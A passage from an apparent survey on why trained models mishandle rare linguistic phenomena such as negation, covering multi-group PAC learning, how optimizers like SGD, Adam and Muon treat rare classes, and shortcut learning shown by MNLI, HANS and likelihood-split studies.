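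A smaller ε helps only if some available rule does well on every phenomenon. Suppose the learner has two rules available. One misreads every contrastive negation and gets everything else right, for an average error of 1%. The other gets every contrastive negation right but misreads 2% of the remaining sentences, for an average error of 1.98%. Given enough data to tell them apart, empirical risk minimization will choose the rule that misreads contrastive negation, and more data will make this choice more certain. Rothblum and Yona (2021), in *Multi-group Agnostic PAC Learnability*, give a geometric version of this example. A small group and a large group each have a nearly perfect dividing line between the two labels, but the lines differ. Minimizing average error can then select the line that suits the large group, even though a much better one exists for the small group.

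Ettinger and colleagues claim that training leads systems to ignore rare phenomena. This is true when handling a rare phenomenon makes the system worse at something more common. The cause is the decision to minimize a uniform average of the error over one particular distribution. The iid assumption plays no part, and PAC theory doesn't require that decision.

Feldman points out another weakness of the theory. A guarantee for every distribution must cover one with so many equally rare types that the training set contains almost none of them. Every learner does badly on such a distribution, whether or not it fits the examples it has seen. The guarantee therefore cannot show that fitting rare examples is worthwhile, even on data where doing so would reduce the error by several points.

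### Guarantees for every group

A researcher can ask for a low error on each phenomenon separately instead of a low average error. Rothblum and Yona formalized this as multi-group agnostic PAC learning. They were concerned with fairness to groups of people, but a group can be any set of inputs, such as all sentences that contain "not". Groups may overlap. For example, a question can also be negated.

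The researcher chooses a collection G of groups, a class H of rules for comparison and a minimum group size γ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learned predictor f must satisfy:

error of f on g ≤ lowest error of any rule in H on g + ε, for every group g in G with probability at least γ

Different groups may have different best rules, so f often has to be a combination of rules that is not itself in H. For example, one word-voting rule can count "superb" in a film's favor and "awful" against it in sentences without "not", and another can do the reverse in sentences with "not". (The votes have to vary in size to avoid ties.) A predictor that checks for "not" and then applies the appropriate rule labels "superb", "not superb", "awful" and "not awful" correctly, which no single word-voting rule can do.

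A learner can use the best rule for each group if the groups don't overlap, but if they do, the rules may disagree about inputs that belong to more than one group. Tosh and Hsu (2021), in *Simple and near-optimal algorithms for hidden stratification and multi-group learning*, handle this with an ordered list of groups, each paired with a rule. The predictor applies the rule paired with the first group on the list that contains the input. The learner starts with one rule for all inputs. Each time it finds a group on which another rule would do sufficiently better, it puts that group and rule at the top of the list. It stops when it can't find another such pair.

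The price in training data has come down a long way. By Tosh and Hsu's calculation, Rothblum and Yona's original method needs a sample that grows as 1/ε⁸, so halving ε multiplies the sample by about 256. The list method needs about eight times as much data for the same improvement. Tosh and Hsu also give a more complicated method that needs only about four times as much, like ordinary agnostic learning. Its excess error on a group is at most proportional to:

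√(ln(|H||G|)/N), where N is the number of training examples in the group

Adding groups raises this bound only slightly. For the word-voting rules, ln|H| is about 693, and a million groups would add only 14 to it. However, *A general condition for fast rates in multi-group learning* (2026) proves that in some cases the excess error must grow with the square root of the logarithm of the number of groups, even when H contains just two rules.

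N includes only examples from the group itself, so a phenomenon that occurs in 1% of sentences still needs about 100 times as much randomly drawn data as one that occurs in all of them. A guarantee for all groups at once can require even more data, since the sample has to include every group. *A One-Inclusion Graph Approach to Multi-Group Learning* (2026) compares this to collecting a full set of coupons, where the last few take longest to find. With n examples, the best achievable error may then fall only as (log n)/n instead of 1/n.

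Computation is a further obstacle. Tosh and Hsu's more complicated method tracks every pair of a group and a rule, which is impossible with 2^1000 word-voting rules. Okoroafor's method avoids this by repeatedly running a form of empirical risk minimization, but the sample it needs to guarantee a given error within each group grows as 1/γ², or 10,000-fold for a group of 1%. The growth drops back to 1/γ if each input belongs to a limited number of groups and a program can list them. Linguistic phenomena that a program can detect might well meet this condition. Ardeshir and colleagues show that, even when every group has a perfect rule, finding one predictor that agrees with some rule in H on each group is NP-hard in general, so probably no efficient method always works. Combining the rules in other ways can avoid the problem in some cases.

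The iid assumption makes it easier to guarantee low error on every group. In *The price of multi-group transductive learning*, Bergam, Deng and Hsu (2026) compare two errors on a group: the lowest a learner can achieve when it has to predict well on all groups, and the lowest it can achieve when it only has to predict well on that one. They assume that for each group, some rule predicts every label correctly. With iid data, the first error is larger by at most a factor that grows very slowly with the sample size, however many groups there are. They also study a setting where the inputs can be any fixed set, and the learner has to predict the label of one randomly chosen example from the labels of all the others. In that setting, the factor can grow in proportion to the number of groups, up to roughly the square root of the sample size.

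Multi-group learning also requires someone to choose the groups. Tosh and Hsu give an example from medical imaging, where a classifier may concentrate its errors on a rare, aggressive form of lung cancer that nobody labeled separately. Rothblum and Yona warn that the guarantee is weak if the groups describe the inputs poorly or the comparison class contains no good rule for those groups. Grammars and earlier error analyses suggest many groups for language, but if no chosen group isolates a phenomenon, the only limit on its error may still be ε/p.

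## How gradient training treats common and rare cases

The guarantees in the previous section apply to any method of finding a rule with a low average loss. A neural network approaches such a rule in many small steps until the researcher stops training. If the early steps mostly fit common cases, the network may still get rare ones wrong when training ends, even if it could represent a rule that gets everything right.

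### Each case's share of a step

Gradient descent starts from arbitrary parameter values. At each step it computes the gradient of the average loss, a list with one slope for each parameter. The slope is the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly. Gradient descent then moves each parameter downhill, in proportion to its slope:

w ← w − α∇L(w)

Here w stands for the parameters, L for the average training loss, ∇L for its gradient and α for the step size.

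Because the loss is an average over examples, its gradient is an average too. Suppose the examples fall into separate cases, such as the different words that a language model has to predict, and case k makes up a share πₖ of them. If Lₖ is the average loss on case k alone, then:

∇L = π₁∇L₁ + π₂∇L₂ + … , with one term for each case

In the gradient averaged over the full training set, a case that makes up 0.01% of the examples has a thousandth of the weight of one that makes up 10%. Developers usually estimate this gradient from a random batch of examples at each step, which is called stochastic gradient descent (SGD). A rare case is missing from many batches and overrepresented in others, so its average weight is the same as in the full gradient.

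Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, show the effect of this weighting in a deliberately oversimplified problem. Each case has a single parameter wₖ of its own, whose correct value is 0, and a loss of ½wₖ². In the average loss, the slope for wₖ is πₖwₖ, so each step multiplies wₖ by 1 − απₖ. After t steps:

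wₖ(t) = (1 − απₖ)ᵗ × wₖ(0)

With a step size of 10, a case with a frequency of 0.1 has a factor of 0, so gradient descent fits it in one step. A case with a frequency of 0.0001 has a factor of 0.999, so gradient descent takes about 693 steps to cover half the distance to the correct value and about 4,600 to cover 99% of it.

Larger steps help little, because with a step size above 20, updates overshoot further each time on the common case and its loss grows without limit. The largest usable step size only halves the time needed to learn the rare case.

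### After the common cases

The rare case's share of the gradient grows during training. If both parameters start at 1, the slope is 0.1 for the common case and 0.0001 for the rare one. After one step, the common case's slope is zero, so the rare case supplies the whole gradient. But the rare case's slope has not grown, and its parameter still covers only 0.1% of the remaining distance at each step.

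Classifiers and language models usually minimize cross-entropy loss, −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives the right answer. This loss never quite reaches zero, so common cases never drop out of the gradient entirely. *Muon in Associative Memory Learning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a simple model that stores unrelated facts, such as the capital of France. In this model, each fact contributes to the gradient in proportion to its frequency times the model's remaining error on it, which is the gap between the predicted and correct probabilities.

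After t steps of gradient descent with a step size of 1, the loss on a fact of frequency π is roughly 1/(πt) when t is large. A small loss is almost equal to the remaining error, so the fact contributes about π × 1/(πt) = 1/t to the gradient. The frequency cancels out, so late in training common and rare facts have about equal influence on each step, but a fact that is 1,000 times rarer still has about 1,000 times the loss.

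These formulas assume that each question always has the same answer. When Li and colleagues add random wrong answers to the data, the excess loss on a fact falls no faster than e^(−απt), ignoring constant factors. The loss then depends on frequency in almost the same way as in Kunstner's problem. The next word in real text is also uncertain, so common words keep contributing errors to every batch even after the model has learned their probabilities as well as it can. These errors cancel out on average, but they make each step noisier.

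### A language model and 10,000 extra digits

Kunstner and colleagues looked for the same pattern in GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model, which they trained from scratch on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from a vocabulary of 50,608. The researchers sorted the tokens by frequency and split them into ten groups, each making up about 10% of the text.

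With SGD, the model made little or no progress on the rarer groups. After 15,000 steps, its average loss on the rarest 10% of the data was still higher than at the start. With Adam, another training algorithm, it made progress on all ten groups. The differences between groups were similar on text held out of training.

A model's loss on rare tokens can rise above its starting value even when the model has learned something about them. An untrained model gives every token about the same probability, for a loss of ln 50,608, or 10.8. If it then learns only how frequent each token is, its loss on a token that occurs once in a million rises to 13.8. The SGD model had probably learned that these tokens were rare, but was not using the context well enough to offset the resulting rise in loss.

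Rare words might also be harder to predict for reasons other than their frequency. To separate the two explanations, the researchers used MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits that gradient descent learns easily. They kept the ten original classes, with about 5,000 images each, and added 10,240 classes with five images each. The new images were copies of existing ones with a small barcode in the corner, and each new label combined the digit with the barcode.

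Gradient descent made almost no progress on the rare classes, which consist of barcoded images and together make up half the data, while Adam made progress on both halves. When trained on the barcoded images alone, where all classes are equally common, both methods reached negligible error within 200 steps. The slowdown therefore came from mixing these images with classes that are far more common, not from the images being too hard to learn.

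Gradient descent eventually fits rare classes. In a small linear model, its loss on the rarest classes fell below the starting value after about 1,000 steps and then kept falling. Class imbalance does not slow gradient descent down when the inputs of all the examples are unrelated to each other, because it then learns each example separately, at a speed that does not depend on how common the example's class is. Common classes normally get ahead because their examples resemble each other, so a step that reduces the loss on one also reduces it on the others. How fast a model learns a linguistic phenomenon therefore depends on the frequency of all the examples that require similar changes to the parameters, which may include examples of other phenomena.

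### Why Adam and sign descent suffer less

Gradient descent uses one step size for parameters whose slopes can differ a thousandfold. Sign descent uses only the sign of each slope, so every parameter moves by the same amount. In the quadratic problem, with both parameters starting at 1 and a step size of 0.01, the common and rare cases each take 100 steps to reach the correct value. Sign descent can then overshoot and oscillate around that value, so it needs smaller steps near the end.

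Adam has a similar effect. It divides a running average of each parameter's gradient by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient. If a case is 1,000 times rarer and all its gradients are 1,000 times smaller, this ratio stays about the same.

Kunstner and colleagues tested this explanation on the last layer of a small transformer. Rescaling the whole gradient to a fixed length helped, but narrowed the gap between common and rare tokens less than sign descent, which performed much like Adam. Giving rare classes more weight in the loss could also speed up SGD, as expected if imbalance was the problem.

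They also proved how fast the loss falls in a simplified problem where all examples of a class are identical. Under gradient descent with very small steps, the loss on class k falls in proportion to 1/(πₖt), where πₖ is the class's frequency and t is training time. Under sign descent it falls exponentially, at a rate that does not depend on the class's frequency. They point out that the problem favors sign descent because each class has its own input coordinate.

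*Scaling Laws for Gradient Descent and Sign Descent for Linear Bigram Models* (Kunstner and Bach, 2025) studies a model that predicts each word from the one before it. When word frequencies follow Zipf's law, the number of steps gradient descent needs to reach a small error grows almost in proportion to vocabulary size. For sign descent, it grows only with the square root of vocabulary size, which makes sign descent about 100 times faster for vocabularies of the usual size.

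Kunstner and Bach call Zipf's law the worst case for gradient descent. If word frequencies fall faster than under Zipf's law, a few common words account for most of the loss, and gradient descent needs about the same number of steps regardless of vocabulary size. In that case, sign descent scales worse than gradient descent.

Adam and its variant AdamW have long been the standard optimizers for training language models, so the slow progress of plain SGD is weak evidence of how those models treat rare words. The imbalance that remains with Adam is more relevant.

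### Muon and the rare facts

Most of a transformer's parameters form matrices. The gradient for a matrix is a sum of simple patterns of different strengths, and in a model that stores facts, common facts tend to produce the strongest patterns. Muon, a training method that Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced in 2024, gives all the patterns the same strength before updating the matrix. Adam rescales each entry of the matrix separately, so when a common and a rare fact both affect an entry, the common one can still determine which way it moves.

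Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning*, compared the Muon and Adam optimizers on a 160-million-parameter language model. After 10,000 steps on web text, the loss on new text was 3.5654 with Muon and 3.9242 with Adam. When they used Muon only for the feed-forward layers and two of the four types of attention matrix, and Adam for the rest, the loss was 3.5858, almost as low as with Muon for all the matrices. Earlier research had identified these as the parts of a transformer that store facts.

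One experiment tested the learning of rare facts by training a model to answer questions about invented people, such as where a person was born or worked. The largest of the 32,768 classes had 196,608 question–answer pairs, while the 16,384 smallest had six each. An answer counted as correct if its first token was correct. Models trained with SGD, Adam and Muon all became nearly perfect on the most common classes. On the rarest, SGD performed poorly, Adam did better, and Muon did better still and varied less between runs.

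Their theorem explains why the methods differ in a one-layer model with K unrelated facts. It gives the probability of the worst-learned fact after a single step from zero that is large enough for the best-learned fact to reach a probability of 1 − ε.

The simulation has 999 facts, and 20% of them supply 80% of the data, so each common fact appears 16 times as often as a rare one. A step of gradient descent raises the score of each right answer in proportion to the fact's frequency, and the model turns scores into probabilities by exponentiating and normalizing them. With ε = 0.1, raising a common fact's right answer to a probability of 90% requires a lead of about 9.1 over each wrong answer. The same step gives a rare fact's right answer a sixteenth of that lead, about 0.57, which yields a probability of 0.18%, compared with 0.10% for random guessing.

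In general, with r for the frequency of a rare fact divided by that of a common one, the theorem gives these results for the worst-learned fact:

- Gradient descent: at most a constant times ε^(−r)K^(r−1)
- Muon: at least 1 − ε(1 + O(log K/K))
- Sign descent, as a stand-in for Adam: at least 1 − ε for some internal representations of the facts, but at most a constant times ε^(−0.7)K^(−0.3) for others

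The O term shrinks towards zero as the number of facts grows, so with Muon the worst-learned fact also has a probability of nearly 90%. Wang and colleagues prove the same bound for Muon over many steps. Sign descent can do equally well, but if the representations of different facts overlap unfavorably, the probability of the worst-learned fact goes to zero as the number of facts grows.

### Follow-up work in 2026

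Li and colleagues reached a similar conclusion for facts with more than two levels of frequency. In their model without wrong answers, Muon's loss falls exponentially at almost the same rate for every fact. Sign descent can match Muon only if someone first rewrites the parameters in terms of the individual facts, which requires knowing how the network represents them. In their simulation with 100 facts, AdamW learned common and rare facts unevenly, and its loss oscillated strongly.

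*Why Muon Outperforms Adam* (2026) also reports an advantage for Muon on uneven data, using a small language model with nine million parameters trained on synthetic text at three levels of imbalance. The loss curved more sharply along the direction of Adam's steps than along Muon's, and the difference grew with the imbalance. Sharper curvature makes large steps riskier.

Muon may learn less evenly in practice than the theorems imply. Many of the proofs assume that each step uses all the training data, but developers train on batches. *From Parallel to Sequential* (2026) reports that small random batches make Muon go back to learning strong patterns before weak ones, at least in simple matrix problems.

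Learning everything at the same speed can also hurt. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) describes tests on handwritten digits with an added pixel that predicted the label only in training. When the pixel was faint, SGD did better than Muon because it learned mainly the digit, while Muon learned the digit and the pixel together. When the pixel was bright, SGD learned mainly the pixel and Muon did better.

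Lezane, Bachoc and colleagues (2026), in *On the Comparison of Optimizers for Imbalanced Learning*, repeated the WikiText-103 experiment with a small GPT-2 model, using SGD, AdamW and Muon. On the rarest 5% of tokens, the loss rose at first and then fell with AdamW and Muon, but rose throughout the experiment with SGD.

They also trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, after removing many of the cars. Over the first 30 iterations, average accuracy on cars was 86.04% with SGD, 91.82% with AdamW and 96.48% with Muon. After 40 iterations, accuracy had reached 99% on cars and on everything else, so on this easy task the choice of optimizer only changed how quickly the network learned to recognize cars.

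### Rare sentences after training

A model can fit the rare cases in its training data and still predict new ones poorly. *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling* (LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell, 2022) tests whether trained models give rare word sequences the right probability. Nobody knows the true probability of an English sentence, so the researchers used an artificial language in which they could calculate it, made up of text generated by a GPT-2 model trained on 1.5 million sentences from the web. They then trained other models on a million sequences from this language and tested them on 500,000 new ones.

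The models underestimated the probability of the new sequences, especially the rarer ones. Training on 30 million sequences reduced the error, but the improvement leveled off. To find where the missing probability had gone, the researchers damaged the test sequences by swapping, deleting, inserting and replacing tokens. The models overestimated the probability of the badly damaged sequences.

Some underestimation is unavoidable, because any imperfect model must, on average, assign sequences drawn from a language a lower log probability than their true one. The increase in error with rarity is more informative, but it may be partly due to length, since long sequences tend to be less probable and also give a model more tokens to get wrong.

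In one model, GPT-2 Medium, error on the training sequences fell to nearly zero by about the fifth pass through the data, at almost the same time for common and rare sequences. Error remained higher for rare sequences only when the sequences were new to the model, so slow learning of rare cases does not explain the result. The models tested are small by current standards, and LeBrun and colleagues warn that their artificial language probably has less structure than a real one.

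### From rare words to negation

Most of these experiments concern rare outputs, such as words a model seldom has to predict or facts it seldom has to recall. They don't show directly how training treats negation, because "not" is a common word and the rare QNLI examples where it matters have the same two labels as all the others. Kunstner and colleagues suggest that inputs and the rules needed to understand a text may also have long tails, but their experiments cover only the tokens that the model predicts.

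Two experiments come closer, though neither uses language. In *How Muon's Spectral Design Benefits Generalization*, Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues (2025) trained a network on colored digits whose color matched their label in 99% of the images. A network could get those right from color alone, much as a system can label most QNLI examples correctly without using negation. The network became nearly perfect on the usual colors whether it was trained with Muon or with either of two methods that lack Muon's matrix step. On digits with the opposite color, it improved much earlier with Muon than with the other two. But in the linear model they analyzed, gradient descent and a simplified Muon eventually reached the same solution, so Muon's advantage there depended on stopping early.

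Lezane and colleagues trained a network to tell from 54 map measurements whether a patch of forest was lodgepole pine or another type. The two labels were about equally common, but aspen, one of the other types, made up only 1.6% of the data. Early in training, accuracy on aspen was 51.40% with SGD and 63.93% with AdamW, compared with 88.25% and 90.99% on the rest. AdamW helped aspen much more than the rest but still left a gap of 27 points. A rare group can therefore lag behind even when its label is common and the optimizer is standard for language models.

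Rare cases may not lag behind common ones throughout training. Suppose a classifier ignores negation and gives almost no probability to the correct label on the 0.4% of QNLI examples where negation changes the label, but gives the correct label 99.9% probability on all other examples. The negation examples would contribute about 0.004 (0.4% × 1) to the total size of the errors in the gradient, and the others about 0.001 (99.6% × 0.001). The negation examples would therefore supply about 80% of the total.

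If the classifier's average error on the other examples is 5% instead of 0.1%, because some are difficult or mislabeled, the negation examples supply only about 7% of the total error. (These shares are based on the sizes of the errors and ignore that different examples may push a parameter in opposite directions.) Rare examples therefore have more influence late in training when the model can fit the common ones more completely.

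With enough training steps, a large neural network usually fits the label-changing negations too. By then it may already rely on other cues for the common examples, and it can memorize the few exceptions individually instead of learning how "not" works.

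## Shortcuts and failure when the data change

When a model has not learned how "not" works, it often handles sentences containing the word by relying on a shortcut, a simple cue that predicts the right answer on most training examples but doesn't determine it. Researchers have studied shortcuts most closely in natural language inference, where one common cue is negation itself.

### Two cues in natural language inference

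In this task, a system decides whether one text, the premise, implies another, the hypothesis (entailment), contradicts it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral).

To build SNLI and MNLI, the two largest datasets of this kind in the 2010s, researchers showed premises to crowd workers (people paid online for small tasks) and asked them to write a hypothesis for each label. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) found that the workers' habits left patterns, called annotation artifacts, in the hypotheses. For example, one worker contradicted a premise about a woman selling bamboo sticks by writing that she was not taking money for them. The words "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing" became strong signs of contradiction.

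Workers also wrote many entailed hypotheses by deleting words from the premise. In SNLI, 8.8% of entailed hypotheses contain only words from their premise, compared with 0.2% of other hypotheses. Because the three labels are about equally common, such a hypothesis is entailed about 96% of the time.

Gururangan and colleagues then trained a simple classifier that saw only the hypotheses. Without the premise, it should have done no better than always choosing the most common label, which is right 34.3% of the time on SNLI and 35.4% on MNLI. It scored 67.0% on SNLI and 53.9% on MNLI. The best full system they tested scored 93.4% on the SNLI examples that this classifier got right and 72.7% on those it got wrong. That system had learned something besides the cues in the hypothesis, but its overall score overstated how well it did inference.

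Negation is common in MNLI but rare in entailed pairs. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) uses a training set of 206,175 MNLI examples, only 1,521 of which (0.7%) are entailments with one of the four negation words above. A model can therefore learn a shortcut based on a common word if the examples that contradict the shortcut are rare. Researchers also use this MNLI split to study group-robust training, which tries to lower the error on the group where a model does worst.

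### Why training keeps the cue

*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) reports that 2,158 pairs in MNLI's training data support the rule "full word overlap means entailment" and 261 contradict it. The rule is right 89% of the time when it applies, and the pairs it gets wrong make up only 0.07% of the 392,702 training examples.

Training still pushes the model to correct those 261 mistakes, but it can do so without learning any grammar. In 133 of the pairs, the premise contains a negation and the hypothesis does not, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A second shortcut, labeling such pairs as contradictions, gets these right. If it mislabels none of the supporting cases, the two shortcuts together are right on about 95% of the pairs with full overlap, and a large network can memorize the remaining 128.

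A model is more likely to rely on a cue that is simple and usually right. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) treats simplicity and reliability as separate factors in a mathematical model of learning. The overlap cue is usually right, and it is simple because a model can compute it while ignoring word order.

Collecting more data in the same way adds both counterexamples and supporting cases without changing their ratio. Having a language model write the data may not help either. In *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026), a seven-billion-parameter model rewrote MNLI pairs without changing their labels, following 12 kinds of instruction, including one to increase word overlap. At most 2.1% of the accepted rewrites had full overlap without entailment.

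### Competency problems

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, describe an ideal dataset with no such cues. They define a competency problem as a task in which no single feature, such as the presence of one word, gives any information about the label. With two labels, this means that for every word xᵢ:

p(y = 1 | xᵢ is present) = 0.5

In sentiment analysis, a competent reader can tell from the context when "amazing" is sarcastic or negated. Gardner and colleagues argue that a test of this ability should not let a system succeed by looking at the word alone. "Amazing" would therefore have to occur equally often in positive and negative reviews, but in real reviews it does not.

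They model the bias in real datasets as selective rejection. Suppose someone draws reviews from the ideal distribution. Whenever a negative review contains "amazing", this person discards it with probability r and draws again. Half of the reviews with "amazing" are positive, and the person keeps all of them. The other half are negative, and the person keeps a share 1 − r. Among the reviews kept:

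p(positive | "amazing") = ½ / (½ + ½(1 − r)) = 1/(2 − r)

This is 50% if r is 0, 52.6% if r is 0.1, and 100% if r is 1. The formula does not include the size of the dataset, so collecting more reviews in the same way never removes the bias.

A larger dataset does make the bias easier to detect. If a word occurs n times, a statistical test will flag it when its share of positive reviews exceeds:

½ + z/(2√n)

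Here z sets how strict the test is. Gardner and colleagues allowed for the 28,000 different words in SNLI, which makes z about 5. At that level, a word with r = 0.1 needs about 9,000 occurrences before its expected share reaches the threshold. If the word occurs in 1% of reviews, the dataset needs about 900,000 reviews. In a dataset of 10,000 reviews, the threshold for this word would be 75%, so the test would almost certainly miss the bias.

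Gardner and colleagues conclude that realistic datasets deviate more and more from competency problems as they grow, but they prove only that the number of words with a detectable bias rises while each word's bias stays the same size. This still matters for training because a weak correlation that is hard to distinguish from chance in a small dataset becomes a reliable cue in a large one. In SNLI, their test flagged many words that earlier analyses had missed, including ordinary ones such as "for" and "near". It flagged far fewer words in a random 24% of the data.

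A correlation in the data does not prove that a model uses it. To check, Gardner and colleagues gave single-word inputs to ALBERT, a small language model trained on SNLI. For each label, they compared the 50 words most associated with it in the data with the 50 least associated. The model gave the label a probability 8 to 15 percentage points higher for the first group than for the second. They acknowledge that one-word inputs are unnatural.

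*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) used whole examples instead. It had a language model edit MNLI pairs to remove a cue while keeping the correct label, then measured how the classifier's probabilities changed. BERT, a pretrained language model from 2018, depended on nine of the ten cues tested, and RoBERTa on six. RoBERTa was unaffected by some signs of contradiction that BERT relied on, though both had trained on the same pairs. The same procedure found no cues that the sentiment classifiers relied on.

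The definition of a competency problem also treats very different words alike. *Overcoming Spurious Correlations in NLP* (He, 2022) separates irrelevant features from necessary ones. The title "Titanic" may predict a good review because famous films tend to get them, but a model should ignore it. The word "not" helps determine the label but doesn't settle it alone. "I don't love dogs" contradicts "I love dogs", while "I don't love cats" is neutral with respect to "I love dogs". A model that ignored "not" to avoid the shortcut would get the first pair wrong.

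### When the phenomenon becomes more common

A shortcut does little harm to average performance as long as counterexamples are rare. The harm grows under distribution shift, when the data a system is used on differ from the data it was trained on. In the simplest kind of shift, a phenomenon becomes more common and nothing else changes.

Suppose a classifier's error is 60% on sentences with the phenomenon and 5% on all others. The formula for splitting the average error gives:

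- Phenomenon in 0.2% of the data: 0.002 × 60% + 0.998 × 5% = 5.1%
- Phenomenon in 20% of the data: 0.20 × 60% + 0.80 × 5% = 16%

The average error triples although the classifier is the same. No one would have noticed the problem from the first figure, because in a random test set of 10,000 examples, the classifier would make only about 11 more mistakes than one with 5% error throughout, and chance alone typically moves the total by about 22.

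The increase equals the change in the phenomenon's share multiplied by the gap between the two error rates. Here that is 19.8% × 55 points, or 10.9 points. A classifier with the same error rate on both kinds of sentence would be unaffected.

Changes of this size do happen. Negation, for example, is more than 20 times as common in film reviews as in SNLI, though only some of those negations change the label. The calculation leaves out changes in the error rates themselves, which can occur when new text uses unfamiliar words or constructions.

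### HANS and the hundred BERTs

McCoy and colleagues tested the overlap cue with HANS, a challenge set (a test set built to contain a chosen phenomenon regardless of how often it occurs naturally). They generated its 30,000 sentence pairs from templates. In every pair, all the words of the hypothesis also appear in the premise, but the premise entails the hypothesis in only half of the pairs. For example, "The doctors visited the lawyer" does not entail "The lawyer visited the doctors", and "If the artist slept, the actor ran" does not entail "The artist slept".

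Four systems trained on MNLI, including BERT, nearly always answered correctly when the label was entailment. When it was not, most of their scores were below 10%, although guessing would give 50%. BERT was wrong on every pair in which the subject and object had changed places.

People also find the HANS sentences somewhat hard, but they do not make the same mistakes. Crowd workers scored 75% on the entailed pairs and 77% on the others, and three linguists averaged 97% overall. Most of the systems could learn to distinguish the two kinds of pairs. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like pairs, about 8% of MNLI's size, to the training data, the systems generally did very well on HANS. The exception was a system that had no information about word order.

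But some of this improvement came from new shortcuts. In one experiment, the added pairs included passive premises that did not entail their hypotheses but none that did. BERT then misclassified every pair in which a passive premise did entail the hypothesis, apparently because it had learned that a passive premise means no entailment.

In a follow-up study, *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) examined how much chance affects what a model learns. They fine-tuned the same pretrained BERT on MNLI 100 times, changing only the order of the training examples and the starting weights of the final classification layer. Accuracy on new MNLI examples ranged from 83.6% to 84.8%, but on HANS pairs with the subject and object swapped, it ranged from 0% to 66.2%, with an average of 19%.

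The average loss on MNLI therefore does not determine how a model will treat word order. Rules that perform very differently on HANS can have almost the same loss on MNLI because so few MNLI pairs distinguish them. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a later finding that the runs relying on overlap and those using grammar lie in separate basins, or low-loss regions of parameter space. Once a run settles in one basin, training does little to move it to the other. Chance differences between runs did not help with every construction, though, as no run got more than 4% of the non-entailed passive pairs right.

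### What the few counterexamples contribute

Later pretrained models did better on HANS. In *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned several models on MNLI and measured their accuracy on all of HANS, where guessing gives 50%. A BERT model without pretraining scored 49.9%, pretrained BERT scored 62.5%, and the larger version of RoBERTa scored 77.1%.

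One possible explanation is that pretraining had taught these models enough grammar that they did not need MNLI's counterexamples. Tu and colleagues tested this by removing counterexamples from MNLI, namely the non-entailed pairs with the most word overlap. When they had removed 6.4% of the training data, most of the pretrained models scored close to chance on HANS. Removing the same number of random examples did not have this effect.

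The pretrained models had thus learned from a minority of the training data. Tu and colleagues found only 727 non-entailed pairs with full overlap in MNLI (McCoy counted 261, presumably because they matched words differently). But the 6.4% of the training data they removed is about 25,000 pairs, so most of those pairs had high but incomplete overlap.

Rare cases also took longer to learn, as expected from the analysis of gradient training. BERT's accuracy on MNLI leveled off after about three passes through the training data, while its accuracy on HANS kept rising until about the tenth. A researcher who stopped training when MNLI accuracy leveled off would miss most of the gain on HANS.

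The number of counterexamples a model needs depends on the phenomenon. In QQP, a dataset of question pairs, Tu and colleagues found 247 pairs with the same words but different meanings. One pair is "Are all dogs smart or can some be dumb?" and "Are all dogs dumb or can some be smart?" Pretraining hardly helped on a challenge set of such pairs, where the best model scored 42.6%. When Tu and colleagues trained models directly on 11,990 of these pairs, the models still struggled to reach 90%, whereas models trained on the same number of HANS pairs quickly reached 100%.

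### Rarity or a misleading cue

A model could fail on HANS because it relies on word overlap instead of grammar, or because it has seen too few sentences like "The judge by the actor stopped the banker" to learn their structure. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (2025) makes a similar distinction for the training that follows pretraining. In one type of experiment, an irrelevant marker, such as a date, accompanies the correct answers. In the other, the examples cover too narrow a range, such as mathematics problems whose answers are all between 1 and 5.

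Figures in He's talk help to separate the two causes by comparing HANS with pairs from MNLI that also have high overlap but no entailment. BERT got 12.9% of the HANS pairs and 82.5% of the MNLI pairs right, while the larger RoBERTa got 56.2% and 93.6%. If BERT had simply equated overlap with entailment, it would have failed on both sets.

Unfamiliar constructions therefore explain part of the failure on HANS, but they do not explain why nearly all of BERT's mistakes came from labelling non-entailed pairs as entailed. It got 99.2% of the entailed pairs right. BERT most likely relies on the overlap cue when it cannot interpret the grammar. However, the comparison may overstate BERT's ability on MNLI, because about half of the counterexamples that McCoy and colleagues counted there could be solved with the negation shortcut.

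In *Benchmarking Long-tail Generalization with Likelihood Splits*, Godbole and Jia (2022) tested models on rare inputs. They used GPT-2 to estimate the probability of each input in an existing dataset, then put the least probable inputs in the test set and left the others for training. On semantic parsing, in which a system turns a question into a database query, the accuracy of T5, a pretrained model, was 78.6% with a random split and 66.0% with a Likelihood Split, a relative increase in error rate of 59%. For other models, error rates showed relative increases of 93% on SNLI and 33% on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions.

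Any difference between training and test data might have caused this, so Godbole and Jia also reversed the splits, training on the improbable inputs and testing on the probable ones. T5's accuracy rose to 83.9%, above its score on the random split. On SNLI, the ELECTRA model's accuracy rose from 91.0% to 96.7%. The models had trouble only when they were trained on common sentences and tested on rare ones.

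Rare sentences also tend to be harder in other ways. T5 scored 71.3% when Godbole and Jia controlled for length, so length accounted for about two-fifths of its drop. Human accuracy on SNLI also fell, from 88.7% to 83.6%.

The SNLI result doesn't fully separate the effects of rarity from those of shortcuts either. A model that saw only the hypotheses scored 70.2% on the random split and 64.6% on the Likelihood Split, so the usual cues work less well on improbable sentences. Some of the full models' drop may come from losing those cues. Semantic parsing is better evidence that rarity causes a drop, because a system has to produce a whole query and cannot do well by linking one word to one of three labels.

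### Large language models in 2025 and 2026

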